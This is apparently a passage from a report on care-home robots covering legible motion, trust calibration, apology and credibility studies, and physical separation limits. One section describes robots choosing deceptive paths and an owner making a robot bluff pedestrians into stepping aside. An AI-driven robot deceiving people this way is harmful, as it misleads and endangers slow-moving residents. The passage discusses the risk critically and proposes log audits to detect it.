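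HERB was the exception, because viewers didn't find its "predictable" path any more expected than its legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. This is a problem for the whole method, because designers need to know what an observer regards as normal before they can exaggerate the robot's motion. A visitor who has never seen a tray robot may have no clear idea of how one normally moves.

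A second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, tested increasingly exaggerated paths for the dot. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. The most exaggerated path left them less confident than a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. Too much exaggeration may make a robot look broken, so *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how far a path may depart from the efficient one.

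Exaggeration can also bring a robot too close to obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes much nearer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that separates it better from the path to the other goal. If the obstacle were a resident sitting by the wall, the robot would make its goal clearer to one person by making another less safe. The rules that keep the robot clear of people therefore have to take priority over the legibility score.

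### Two experiments in a hallway

People who watch videos don't have to get out of the way. Goyal and colleagues therefore built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory, and had 45 people walk up and down it to put stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot kept coming the other way at 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. Each person met it under five control programs, which differed in what the robot's motion was meant to convey:

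- One made the robot's destination obvious.
- One picked a passing side at random and steered towards it early.
- One steered early towards the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
- One, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from the two parties' movements.
- One only made progress and avoided collisions, without trying to convey anything.

The researchers measured how abruptly people sped up and slowed down, and asked them to rate the robot. They also calculated how long before their closest point the person and the robot were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance, and the robot's share of the avoidance.

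| What the motion conveyed | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Passing settled | Robot's share of avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s before | 23% |
| Passing side, adapted to the person | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s before | 19% |
| Passing side, random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s before | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s before | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s before | 9% |

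People moved more smoothly with all three programs that conveyed a passing side than with the other two. At the speeds people walked, 1.63 seconds corresponds to roughly 2.3 metres between person and robot, and 0.28 seconds to about 40 centimetres.

The comparison is a little unfair to the destination program because the hallway had two ends and the robot always went to the other one, so everybody already knew the destination its motion conveyed. In a corridor lined with bedrooms, a resident might well want to know that the robot is about to turn into room 12.

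An early signal evidently helps even when it is for the side people don't customarily use. Most encounters ended with robot and person passing on the customary side, so another possible explanation for the better programs' results is that they matched local custom. But the program that chose a side at random did so only about half the time, and people still moved more smoothly around it than around the robot that gave no signal.

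The effect of clear signalling is harder to separate from the effect of giving way. The programs that people rated most competent also did the most avoiding, so people may have liked them for getting out of the way. But even the best program did only 23% of the avoiding, and the human did the rest. Students with an average age of 22 could do this easily. A resident with a walking frame can't do three-quarters of the avoiding, however clearly the robot shows which side it has chosen.

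### Smoother walking, unchanged ratings

The random-side program made people's movements smoother, but people didn't rate it better than the program that conveyed nothing. One rating item was whether people could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, and the answers didn't differ significantly between any of the programs.

The gap widened in the second experiment, in which another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. This time the robot used only three programs: Social Momentum, the adaptive program and the one that conveyed nothing. The person and the robot settled how they would pass each other 2.35 seconds before their closest point with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive program and 0.81 seconds with the one that conveyed nothing. People sped up and slowed down significantly less with Social Momentum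 than with the program that conveyed nothing, but their ratings of the three programs didn't differ significantly.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to a robot's movement at the edge of their attention without consciously judging it. A simpler explanation is that people concentrating on a listening test don't form much of an opinion about a robot, and their ratings did vary less than those in the first experiment. Either way, a care home that relied on a satisfaction survey could miss an improvement in how its robot moves. Smoother walking doesn't necessarily mean fewer falls, but it is more closely related to safety than a rating is.

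The researchers expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. The robot didn't measure attention or exaggerate its motion more for people looking at their phones, so adjusting λ to the pedestrian remains untested. The benefit seemed larger for people who walked faster, although the evidence for this was statistically weak. If the pattern is real, slow walkers would benefit less than these averages suggest.

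People who can tell early what a robot will do don't always act early. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes, and push it back on course if it was about to make a mistake. When the robot was usually right, people stepped in with 16% of the path left if its motion was legible and 14% if it was predictable. When it was usually wrong, they waited until about 4% or 5% was left with either kind of motion. Legibility made no significant difference to how well people predicted failures, but with only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

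### Lights, words and body language

A robot can also show its intentions by means other than its path. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab compared several signals on Spot, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. They showed 210 people online ten short videos each of Spot at a crossing, turning, passing a pedestrian or setting off. Viewers chose what it would do next from six options, such as "turn left" or "let the pedestrian go ahead".

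Without any signal, people identified Spot's intention correctly about 14% of the time, no better than the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. Body motion raised accuracy to 44%. Spot leaned in the direction it was about to turn, stretched forward before moving ahead, and bowed, crouched or sat to give way. Accuracy was 58% with lights on a display, 82% with speech, and 88% with text on the display.

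The confidence ratings are more worrying. People who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7, even though they were nearly always wrong. People who saw body motion were right three times as often but less confident, at about 4.2. An unsignalled robot is therefore riskier than it looks. Pedestrians who know they can't predict it can wait for it to pass, but they may instead be fairly sure of a wrong guess and walk into its path.

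Several features of the study favoured words. The display read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left", so viewers mostly had to match the two. The researchers had enlarged the display in the videos and shown viewers a diagram of the signals beforehand. Viewers did not have to read the display from an angle, in a noisy corridor or in a second language, and they had nothing else to do. The researchers had not tried to make the body movements as legible as possible, so a better design might beat 44%.

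The accuracy figures are best read as a ranking under good conditions. They support putting a short message on the care home's robot, but they don't justify expecting 88% of residents to understand it.

Robots that have a head can also turn it to show their intentions. Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, stopped a humanoid's arm partway to a touchscreen and asked 28 young adults to touch the spot it was heading for. Their guesses were off by an average of 12 centimetres when the arm stopped after 60% of its path, and 8.5 centimetres when it stopped after 80%. People answered fastest when the robot only turned its head towards the target, and most accurately when it looked and pointed together. However, a resident may still mistake a turn of the head for a sign that the robot has seen her.

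### Pauses and mixed signals

Legible motion can't show why a robot has paused. When the tray robot stops, the resident gets no new evidence from its path, so she still can't tell whether it is waiting for her.

The robot therefore needs to do something that only a waiting robot would do. Spot can crouch, but a cart has to find another way, such as backing up against the wall or displaying "Please go ahead". A message like that also commits the robot to waiting. If it finishes its calculation and sets off while she is beside it, she would have been better off with no message.

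Two parties who are both willing to adapt can get stuck. Goyal and colleagues describe a program by Cathcart and colleagues that breaks the deadlock by making a robot commit to one side quickly and visibly. But the two most successful programs in the hallway kept adapting, and people complained that the random-side robot, which never changed its choice during an encounter, "didn't adapt to my walking style". A sensible rule would be for the robot to adapt while the person is still some way off, then keep to its chosen side unless that would be dangerous.

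Signals can also contradict each other. A robot's body may face one way while it travels another, or its display may still read "TURNING LEFT" after the software has changed the route. Cohen and colleagues tested this with videos in which, for example, the text indicated a right turn while Spot's body turned left. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, especially when body motion contradicted words or lights. But they were no less confident than people who saw no signal, and they trusted the robot only slightly less.

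The researchers had expected a bigger drop. A small one may be a safety problem, because a robot that gives contradictory signals probably has a fault, and people would be safer if they noticed and kept their distance. Designers can't count on people to do this, but they can prevent some of these conflicts by controlling the display and the wheels from the same plan and clearing the message whenever the plan changes.

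### Who is watching?

Almost everything so far assumes one observer who can see the whole robot. A care-home corridor may contain a resident with a walking frame, a nurse coming up from behind and someone in a chair by the wall. If the robot veers right, its intention may be clear to the resident, but the person in the chair may think it is heading for her.

*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) describes an earlier study of restaurant robots that found this kind of trade-off. Paths tailored to one customer helped that customer infer the robot's goal, but could make it harder for others to do so. Legibot's own planner predicts the path to each possible goal, then favours a path that resembles the one to the true goal and differs from the rest. It ignores any part of the path outside the observer's field of view, assumed to be 120 degrees wide, and favours paths that keep the robot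 within that field. The path changes as the observer turns her head.

The robot must still choose whose view to plan for. In the corridor, it should probably plan for whoever would have to move first, and rely on distance and low speed to protect the others. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) gives a more general method for observers who see only part of what happens, which lets a robot choose between routes partly by how much each would reveal to the person watching. A robot could use it to approach a blind corner along the outer wall, where people can see it sooner.

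Poor sight and hearing change the ranking of signals. Text came first and speech second in the MIT study, but text is useless to a resident who can't read it, and speech to one who can't hear it. Cohen and colleagues found that adding a second signal to speech or text didn't make viewers more accurate. Those viewers could presumably take in both signals, though, and a second signal matters most to people who miss the first.

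Suppose a quarter of residents can't make out the robot's speech and a fifth can't read its display. If the two problems were unrelated, only 5% would miss both. Sight and hearing often decline together in old age, so the true share would be higher, though at most a fifth. If the robot also moved over early, some of those people would notice, because someone who can't read a screen may still see a waist-high cart change course. A blind resident has to rely almost entirely on sound, so the robot should stop well short of her unless she has clearly responded.

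### Motion that misleads

A legible path maximises the probability that an observer will infer the robot's true goal. A robot that can calculate this probability can also deceive her, by choosing a path that maximises the probability of a false goal instead. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) includes deception among the uses of the legibility method. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a single planner with a setting that runs from 1 for the most legible motion, through 0 for predictable motion, to −1 for the most ambiguous. They tested it only in simulation, without human observers, but it shows how little the software has to change to switch from revealing a robot's intentions to hiding them.

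Some researchers study deceptive motion for games and contests. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes planners that visit a decoy before going to the real goal. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) presents a robot that snatches things away during a handover, as ice cream sellers in Turkey do to amuse their customers. Its designers gave it a special hand so that an unplanned collision would be harmless. Unlike these sellers' customers, a bystander in a corridor does not expect to be tricked and has not agreed to it.

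An engineer who thinks only about efficiency and collisions could give a robot a deceptive path without intending to. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) describes an "ambiguous" trajectory, in which a robot drives straight ahead, equally far from two targets, and turns towards the real one late. The tray robot does this if it keeps to the middle of the corridor until the last moment. In the paper's "switching" trajectory, the robot alternates between the two targets as it advances, much as a robot does when its software keeps changing which side to take.

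The paper assumes that people who have seen one deceptive trajectory won't be fooled by it again, and its user study found that varying the trajectories kept the deception working over repeated encounters. Care-home staff would therefore probably learn to allow for a robot that always swerves late to the right, but would find it much harder to anticipate one that swerves late to either side.

A robot's owner could also get faster deliveries through deliberate bluffing, by making the robot look as if it won't stop, so that people step aside, even if it would brake. The bluff works best on people who can move quickly, and it frightens those who can't. A care home could check for this because the robot's logs record where it was going and how it moved. An inspector could use them to calculate what an observer would most likely have believed about the robot's intentions at each moment, and look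 for encounters in which that belief was wrong until it was too late to step aside.

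## When do people trust a robot too much or too little?

People are most likely to trust a robot too much when they are under pressure, can't easily check its advice, and assume it was designed for the job. They are likely to trust it too little after it has annoyed them or given false alarms. The best-known experiments on both problems are small, and some support weaker conclusions than people usually draw from them.

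### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a robot as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. According to Holbrook, Holman and colleagues in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, people can overtrust a robot by underestimating either the chance that its recommendation is wrong or the harm that following it could cause.

Suppose the care home's residents walk round a certain corner 1,000 times a year, and the floor there is wet on 50 of those occasions. A resident who looks for herself notices a wet floor 60% of the time. The tray robot detects 90% of wet floors on dark tiles, but only 20% on pale linoleum. If the robot's misses are unrelated to hers, residents walk onto a wet floor this many times a year:

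| What residents do | On dark tiles | On pale linoleum |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the robot and look for themselves | 20 | 20 |
| Rely on the robot and stop looking | 5 | 40 |
| Look for themselves and heed its warnings | 2 | 16 |

In the tiled wing, residents who ignore the robot walk onto a wet floor ten times as often as those who heed it and also look for themselves. In the linoleum wing, residents who rely on the robot and stop looking walk onto a wet floor twice as often as those who ignore it. A resident who learned to rely on the robot in the tiled wing could easily make this mistake after moving to the linoleum one.

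Most of a good detector's warnings can still be false, which gives people a reason to ignore them. If the robot also warns about 10% of dry floors, it gives 95 false warnings a year on the tiles and only 45 true ones. A resident who checks after each warning will find the floor dry about two times out of three. She may decide that the robot is useless, even though waiting a minute unnecessarily is much better than falling.

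### Following a robot through smoke

The most famous experiment on overtrust, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), tested whether people who had just seen a robot make mistakes would still follow it in an emergency.

For *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, steered by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

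Once the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. People who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to refuse.

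The other 16 took part in exploratory versions with different failures. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it made its mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way and no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. So 11 of the followers and all five of the others must have been in the exploratory versions.

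Most of the people the robot directed to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in. That group would include anyone who stood still and waited for better instructions, so the result does not show that most people followed the robot.

The main result rests on 13 people, all of whom followed the robot after seeing it fail. With so few people, that is compatible with a true rate of following as low as about 75%. Because every participant followed the robot, the experiment couldn't show whether those 13 trusted it less than the others did, and some may have followed it with serious misgivings.

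### Was it really overtrust?

When the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the experiment in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, his readers raised several good objections.

One possible explanation is that the volunteers didn't believe in the fire. They knew they were in a study, and an emergency robot had appeared just before an emergency. Someone who thinks the smoke is fake loses nothing by following the robot. However, in the same research group's earlier simulations, where nobody could have been in danger, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If disbelief were the whole explanation, they should have followed it at least as readily. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of danger may increase overtrust, partly because people feel less responsible for a decision when they can leave it to someone or something else. But a physical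 robot in a smoky corridor differs from a simulation in many ways, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

The volunteers may also have kept following the robot out of obedience to the researchers, who had told them to follow it. This would weaken the result as evidence about robots, but it would still be relevant to a care home, where staff will often tell residents to do what a robot says.

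Other readers thought the volunteers had sensibly judged the two tasks separately. A satnav can get one route wrong and the next one right, and a robot built for emergencies might be better at finding exits than meeting rooms. People who heard that it had broken down and then saw it working again could also have assumed that somebody had fixed it. This is reasonable up to a point, but both tasks involve guiding people around the same building, so failure at one should at least lower confidence in the other.

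The most serious objection is that smoke filled the corridor leading back to the entrance. People learn not to walk into smoke, and a brightly lit robot may have been the easiest thing to see. In the main study the robot was also pointing to an exit, so following it was defensible. Following the robot to the dark room is better evidence of overtrust because doing so could only waste time, but far fewer people faced that choice.

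The experiment also didn't compare the robot with a human guide or a flashing sign. One reader thought an LED sign with the words "this way" would have worked just as well. If so, people trust official-looking emergency equipment in general, including robots.

### Later evacuation tests

Holbrook and colleagues designed a virtual-reality test that addresses some of these problems. A robot first shows participants around a university building, tells them they can go anywhere and use any exit, and follows them while they explore. If they later follow the robot, it is harder to argue that they thought they had to. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and then a gunman starts shooting.

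For some people, the robot announces that it will power down, which shows what they would do without its advice. It tells others to hide when they could escape through nearby exits. Finally, it tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman, although they have seen other people get out safely through closer ones. The researchers measure overtrust by how closely people follow this advice. They report that people took the virtual attack seriously and behaved much as people had in physical tests. People still know that virtual bullets can't hurt them, so the team has been adding suits that use electrical stimulation to make injuries painful.

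Physical tests don't always produce such obedience. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes another group's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of people followed a robot's guidance. Crowds may explain part of the difference. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them, and a lone volunteer in a corridor has no crowd to follow. In one of Wagner's own virtual experiments, where some people saw a crowd running the opposite way from the robot's exit, more people followed a robot that led them all the way out than robots that stood still and pointed to the next robot.

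People in a full dining room may therefore trust an evacuation robot too little, even if a resident alone in her bedroom would trust the same robot too much. Too little trust can also be deadly. Wagner mentions that after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began.

### The robot's record against a person's memory

People can overtrust a robot even when there is no emergency. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied how people respond when a family's healthcare robot contradicts what a person remembers. Participants were more likely to follow the robot's recommendation than the person's memory, and they most often explained the conflict by saying the person had forgotten or overlooked something.

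Following the robot is often the right choice, because an electronic record doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Worryingly, though, many people in the study still tended to follow the robot when they suspected that it had malfunctioned or been tampered with. They overtrusted it whether it told them a lot or very little about how it worked. In a care home, a resident might say that she has taken her tablets while the robot says she hasn't. If a carer suspects a fault but gives her the tablets anyway, she could get a double dose. Counting the tablets left in the packet would show whether she had already taken them.

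### Mistakes by a charming robot

People in the smoke-filled corridor followed a robot minutes after it had made mistakes, but they seem less forgiving in conversation. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk and make decisions with Pepper, the humanoid robot from the curtain experiments. Half met an expressive Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while the others met a motionless one that followed the same script.

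In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with Pepper, a robot controlled by a hidden operator. After some small talk, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one of the others. He then ranked five paintings, and Pepper criticized his ranking. The researchers measured Pepper's influence by how often he changed his mind to match its suggestions. Pepper made sense for two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, wandered off the subject and gave illogical reasons for its advice.

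Pepper's influence fell by more than half once it began making errors. The men's reported trust also dropped sharply, whichever version they had met.

When the expressive robot made errors, sensors on participants' foreheads showed more activity in a brain region that monitors broken expectations and in another that helps people work out what others intend. The two regions also began to work more closely together. Men who met the motionless robot did not show this coordinated response. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that the men treated the expressive robot's errors more like bad manners and the motionless robot's more like technical glitches.

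Oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, also rose during the errors. Among men who met the expressive robot, those with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers suggest that the hormone made the men more watchful.

Whether the expressive robot lost more trust is less clear. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it fell faster and further. But in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026), four of the researchers, Ayaz, de Visser, Krueger and Topoglu, write that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors. The second account fits the published abstract better, since the abstract lists differences between the two robots mostly in brain activity and hormones.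 Exploratory analyses suggest that the brain response raises oxytocin, which is associated with lower trust and then less influence. Further checks supported this chain, but the abstract calls that support small.

An earlier pilot makes the brain results harder to interpret. In *Using fNIRS to assess the effects of robot errors on social cognition*, Topoglu, Joshi and colleagues tested eight people and found the opposite pattern, with more activity in the region for judging intentions when Pepper made sense. Topoglu (2026), in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, suggests the effect of errors depends on the task. But the pilot used the same kinds of task as the later study, so its small sample is a likelier explanation.

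All 50 participants were young men, and they met only one model of robot, so their reactions are weak evidence of how an eighty-five-year-old woman would respond to a robot that interrupts her.

Trusting a robot less after it makes errors can be reasonable. Pepper's advice had become illogical, so the men who stopped taking it were right to do so. The danger, which the experiment didn't test, is that people could also stop trusting the robot on things it still does well. A resident might ignore a wet-floor warning because the robot interrupted her story, even though the interruption has no bearing on whether its floor sensor works.

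Other studies have found people more forgiving of a robot's mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) reports that people noticed a robot's mistakes but liked it significantly more than a flawless one. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a study suggesting that people may trust an expressive, communicative robot assistant more, even if it makes mistakes. Some people might also lie to such a robot to avoid hurting its feelings, so letting it collect its own feedback would be unwise.

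The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Someone can like a clumsy robot and still not take its advice. But pleasant behaviour may also lead people to trust a robot more than they should. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people took turns with a robot in an outdoor search. The robot then recommended answers in a reasoning test, and nobody told the participants which answers were right. The paper's subtitle summarises the result as "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong".

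### The oven warning that nobody heeds

A robot's manners can affect safety even when its information is perfect. In *Does a Loss of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, Menon and Holthaus define social credibility as how well a robot follows the norms of its setting. They argue that it matters for safety because most assistive robots can only prompt people to act. Designers want older people to keep doing things for themselves, so the robot tells its user that the oven is on and leaves her to turn it off, which means the warning fails if she ignores it.

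A robot can lose social credibility by interrupting too often or at bad moments, coming too close, or following someone into the bathroom. It can regain credibility by behaving better. What counts as good behaviour also changes over time. A robot that is allowed to follow a small child into her bedroom should stop as she grows up.

An annoyed user may stop heeding the robot or switch it off. In one study that Menon and Holthaus cite, drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed-warning system, even though they agreed it was helpful. A user may also mistake a warning for a malfunction. Airline pilots have tried to debug their cockpit automation when it did something they didn't expect. If a robot warns a woman that the oven is on and she is sure she turned it off, she may look for a fault in the robot while the oven stays on.

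Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, tested the idea with 30 people in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot experiments. Each person solved sudoku puzzles while a robot patrolled. The robot interrupted them four times, once about an oven left on, twice about power plugs and once about an overheating second robot. They were free to ignore the interruptions.

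For half of the participants, the robot kept a suitable distance, approached from the front and said "Excuse me?". For the other half, it passed too close, came up from behind with its head down and said "Hey!". Both groups received the same hazard warnings.

People tended to respond more often to the polite robot, especially at the second warning about the plugs. When they got up for the polite robot, they almost always dealt with the hazard, while some who got up for the rude one went to look and then decided to do nothing. But the researchers describe this only as a trend, and with 15 people in each group they hadn't expected statistically significant differences. The rude robot was only slightly less liked, with an average likeability of 3.58 out of 5 compared with 3.96, so its rudeness may have been too mild. The study also varied several behaviours at once, so it can't show whether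 people minded the tone of voice or the robot creeping up behind them.

The university's later summaries are worded more confidently. Menon's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, part of the guidance for social care published by the University of York, describes the link between credibility and safety as demonstrated. The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* adds that people were more likely to accept the polite robot's assessment even where it contradicted their own experience, most clearly when the hazard was minor. This is useful when the robot is right, but when it is wrong, its politeness makes overtrust worse.

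### Saving interruptions for emergencies

Menon recommends giving the robot a "disengagement threshold", an estimated level of credibility below which it changes how it interrupts people. It can then skip or delay alerts that don't affect safety, give them less often, approach more slowly or lower its volume. The tray robot might stop offering tea to a resident who has waved it away all morning, so that she will still listen when it warns her about a wet floor.

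The remedy is sensible, but it requires the robot to estimate its own credibility. The robot could count how many of its prompts people act on, but a resident who refuses tea may just not be thirsty. It also has to identify which alerts are unimportant. Menon cites offers of food and drink as routine behaviour that the robot can leave out, but those offers help prevent dehydration in someone who forgets to drink.

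Menon and Holthaus also raise the harder question of what a robot should do when someone ignores an urgent warning, such as one about an oven left on. Repeating the warning may reduce the robot's credibility and make the person less likely to heed the next one, but staying silent leaves the oven on. In a care home, the robot could call a member of staff after one failed attempt, but if the person lives alone, there may be nobody nearby to call.

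### Who gets the blame?

After an error, people's trust in a robot depends partly on whom they blame. Someone who blames her own memory has no reason to trust the robot less, even if the robot was wrong.

*Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes research on how people divide blame. In one experiment, people blamed a robot almost as much as they blamed its human partner when they were told it was autonomous, but only about as much as environmental circumstances when they were told it wasn't. Another experiment found that people held partners more responsible when the partners seemed to have less agency, so the effect of apparent agency on blame isn't settled.

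People also preferred robots that blamed themselves to robots that blamed the person or the team, but this preference is a poor guide to what a robot should say. If the tray robot apologises every time it hits a badly parked trolley, the staff will look for a fault in the robot and keep leaving trolleys in the corridor. Stedtler and Leventi raise a separate concern about robots that people see as female. In one study, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices, and robots designed to suit that preference could reinforce the expectation that women should smooth things over.

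People often have to put a robot's error right, whoever gets the blame. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) analysed videos of 17 people playing noughts and crosses against Epi, a humanoid robot that sometimes failed to grasp a ball or dropped it. The players helped it physically, tried to interpret what it was doing and offered it emotional support. They were adults under 35 sitting at a table, whereas a care-home resident who bends down to pick up something the tray robot has dropped could fall.

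### Do apologies and explanations help?

An apology can restore people's trust in a robot without making the robot more reliable. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) studies attempts to repair trust in a simulated hospital task. People choose whether to let a robot deliver medicines on its own or steer it themselves, and they also have to count medicines. The robot succeeds 75% of the time when it delivers on its own.

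Suppose a nurse doesn't know this figure and thinks the robot's success rate is equally likely to be 75% or 95%. She should expect it to succeed on 85% of its deliveries. If the first delivery fails, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the true rate is 75% from 50% to 83%, and she should lower her estimate to 78%. It would take seven successful deliveries in a row to bring her estimate back to 85%, so it can be rational for trust to fall quickly and recover slowly.

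An automatic apology shouldn't change the nurse's estimate, because a robot that succeeds 75% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time would both apologise after a failure. If the apology persuades her to trust the robot as much as before, it has made her trust less accurate. An explanation can be more useful. If the robot tells her that a closed door blocked its route, she can check the door and decide whether it is likely to be blocked again. But a fluent, false explanation could do more harm than an apology.

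Topoglu and colleagues have not yet tested whether Pepper could win back trust by admitting its errors or apologising. *Helping or watching it happen* mentions evidence that explanations and attempts at repair can restore trust.

Showing people more of what a robot has picked up can also lower their opinion of it. In *Should robots display what they hear?* (2025), Rudaz and Licoppe studied people talking to a Pepper robot that displayed a transcript of their words on its chest. In the two moments they analysed in detail, people accepted something the robot said or did until they read the transcript and saw that it had misheard them. Rudaz and Licoppe warn that a transcript can turn a smooth exchange into a failed one. The transcript may still be worth showing on a robot that takes lunch orders, because a resident with a nut allergy needs to know before the food arrives that the robot has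 misheard her.

Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. Unlike an apology, a warning before anything goes wrong gives people a chance to change what they do. The tray robot can't see water on pale linoleum, but it can use its map to detect when it enters the wing with that flooring. It could then display "I can't check this floor" to give residents a reason to look down.

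## Could physical limits make social skill unnecessary?

Physical limits can provide most of the protection people need from a small, slow robot with one simple job, even if the robot understands nothing about people. These limits are harder to apply to robots that walk on two legs, and they do little to prevent harm from causes other than collisions, such as a blocked corridor or a bath that is too hot.

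### The case for a robot that understands nobody

A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need social skill because it is too light and slow to hurt the feet it bumps into. A care home could buy a tray robot built on the same principle, with a light frame, thick padding, weak motors and a scanner that stops it whenever anyone comes near. Even if the robot misread every resident, the usual result would be a soft bump or a delayed meal.

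Physical limits are also easier to check than social skill. An inspector can weigh the robot, time its braking and measure how hard it pushes. The limits protect a confused or sleeping resident as well as an alert one, because they don't depend on predicting what she will do. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on standards or on ethical and social questions.

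Factories already use two kinds of physical limits for robots that share space with workers. One keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before hitting them, and the other lets it touch them but limits the force.

### Keeping far enough away

The first method is called speed and separation monitoring. The robot has to keep at least the protective separation distance from people, which COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* defines as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and anyone in the shared workspace. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) breaks it down into parts, which add up like this:

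S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

- v_h(T_r + T_s) is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts (T_r) and brakes (T_s).
- v_r T_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is its braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

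Suppose the tray robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and, from a speed of 1 metre per second, 0.4 seconds to brake. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Leaving out C, the distances are:

| | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk towards the robot | 0.80 m | 0.35 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.02 m |
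| Sensor error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.20 m** | **0.50 m** |

In the care home's corridor, the gap between the robot and the resident's walking frame is at most 25 centimetres, even with the two against opposite walls. The required separation is at least 26 centimetres however slowly the robot moves, because a person can cover 16 centimetres while the robot reacts, and sensor error adds another 10. The robot therefore has to stop before the resident reaches it, at either speed.

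Few people with a walking frame can move at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot could safely assume a speed of 0.5 metres per second, the minimum distance would drop to 15 centimetres and it could creep past her. But it would have to recognise slow walkers reliably and notice anyone faster nearby, such as a grandson running up behind her.

Real distances are often longer because of C, the allowance for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, describes a sensor mounted above a robot arm, with a total response time of 0.3 seconds. The distance is 0.97 metres if only a forearm and hand can get in undetected, and at least 1.45 metres if the sensor can't reliably detect an arm at all.

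The robot can slow gradually as a person approaches instead of braking hard at the last moment. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an outer warning field, in which the robot slows steadily, and an inner protective field, in which it stops. If the fields begin 2.4 and 1.2 metres from the robot, it runs at half speed when a person is 1.8 metres away.

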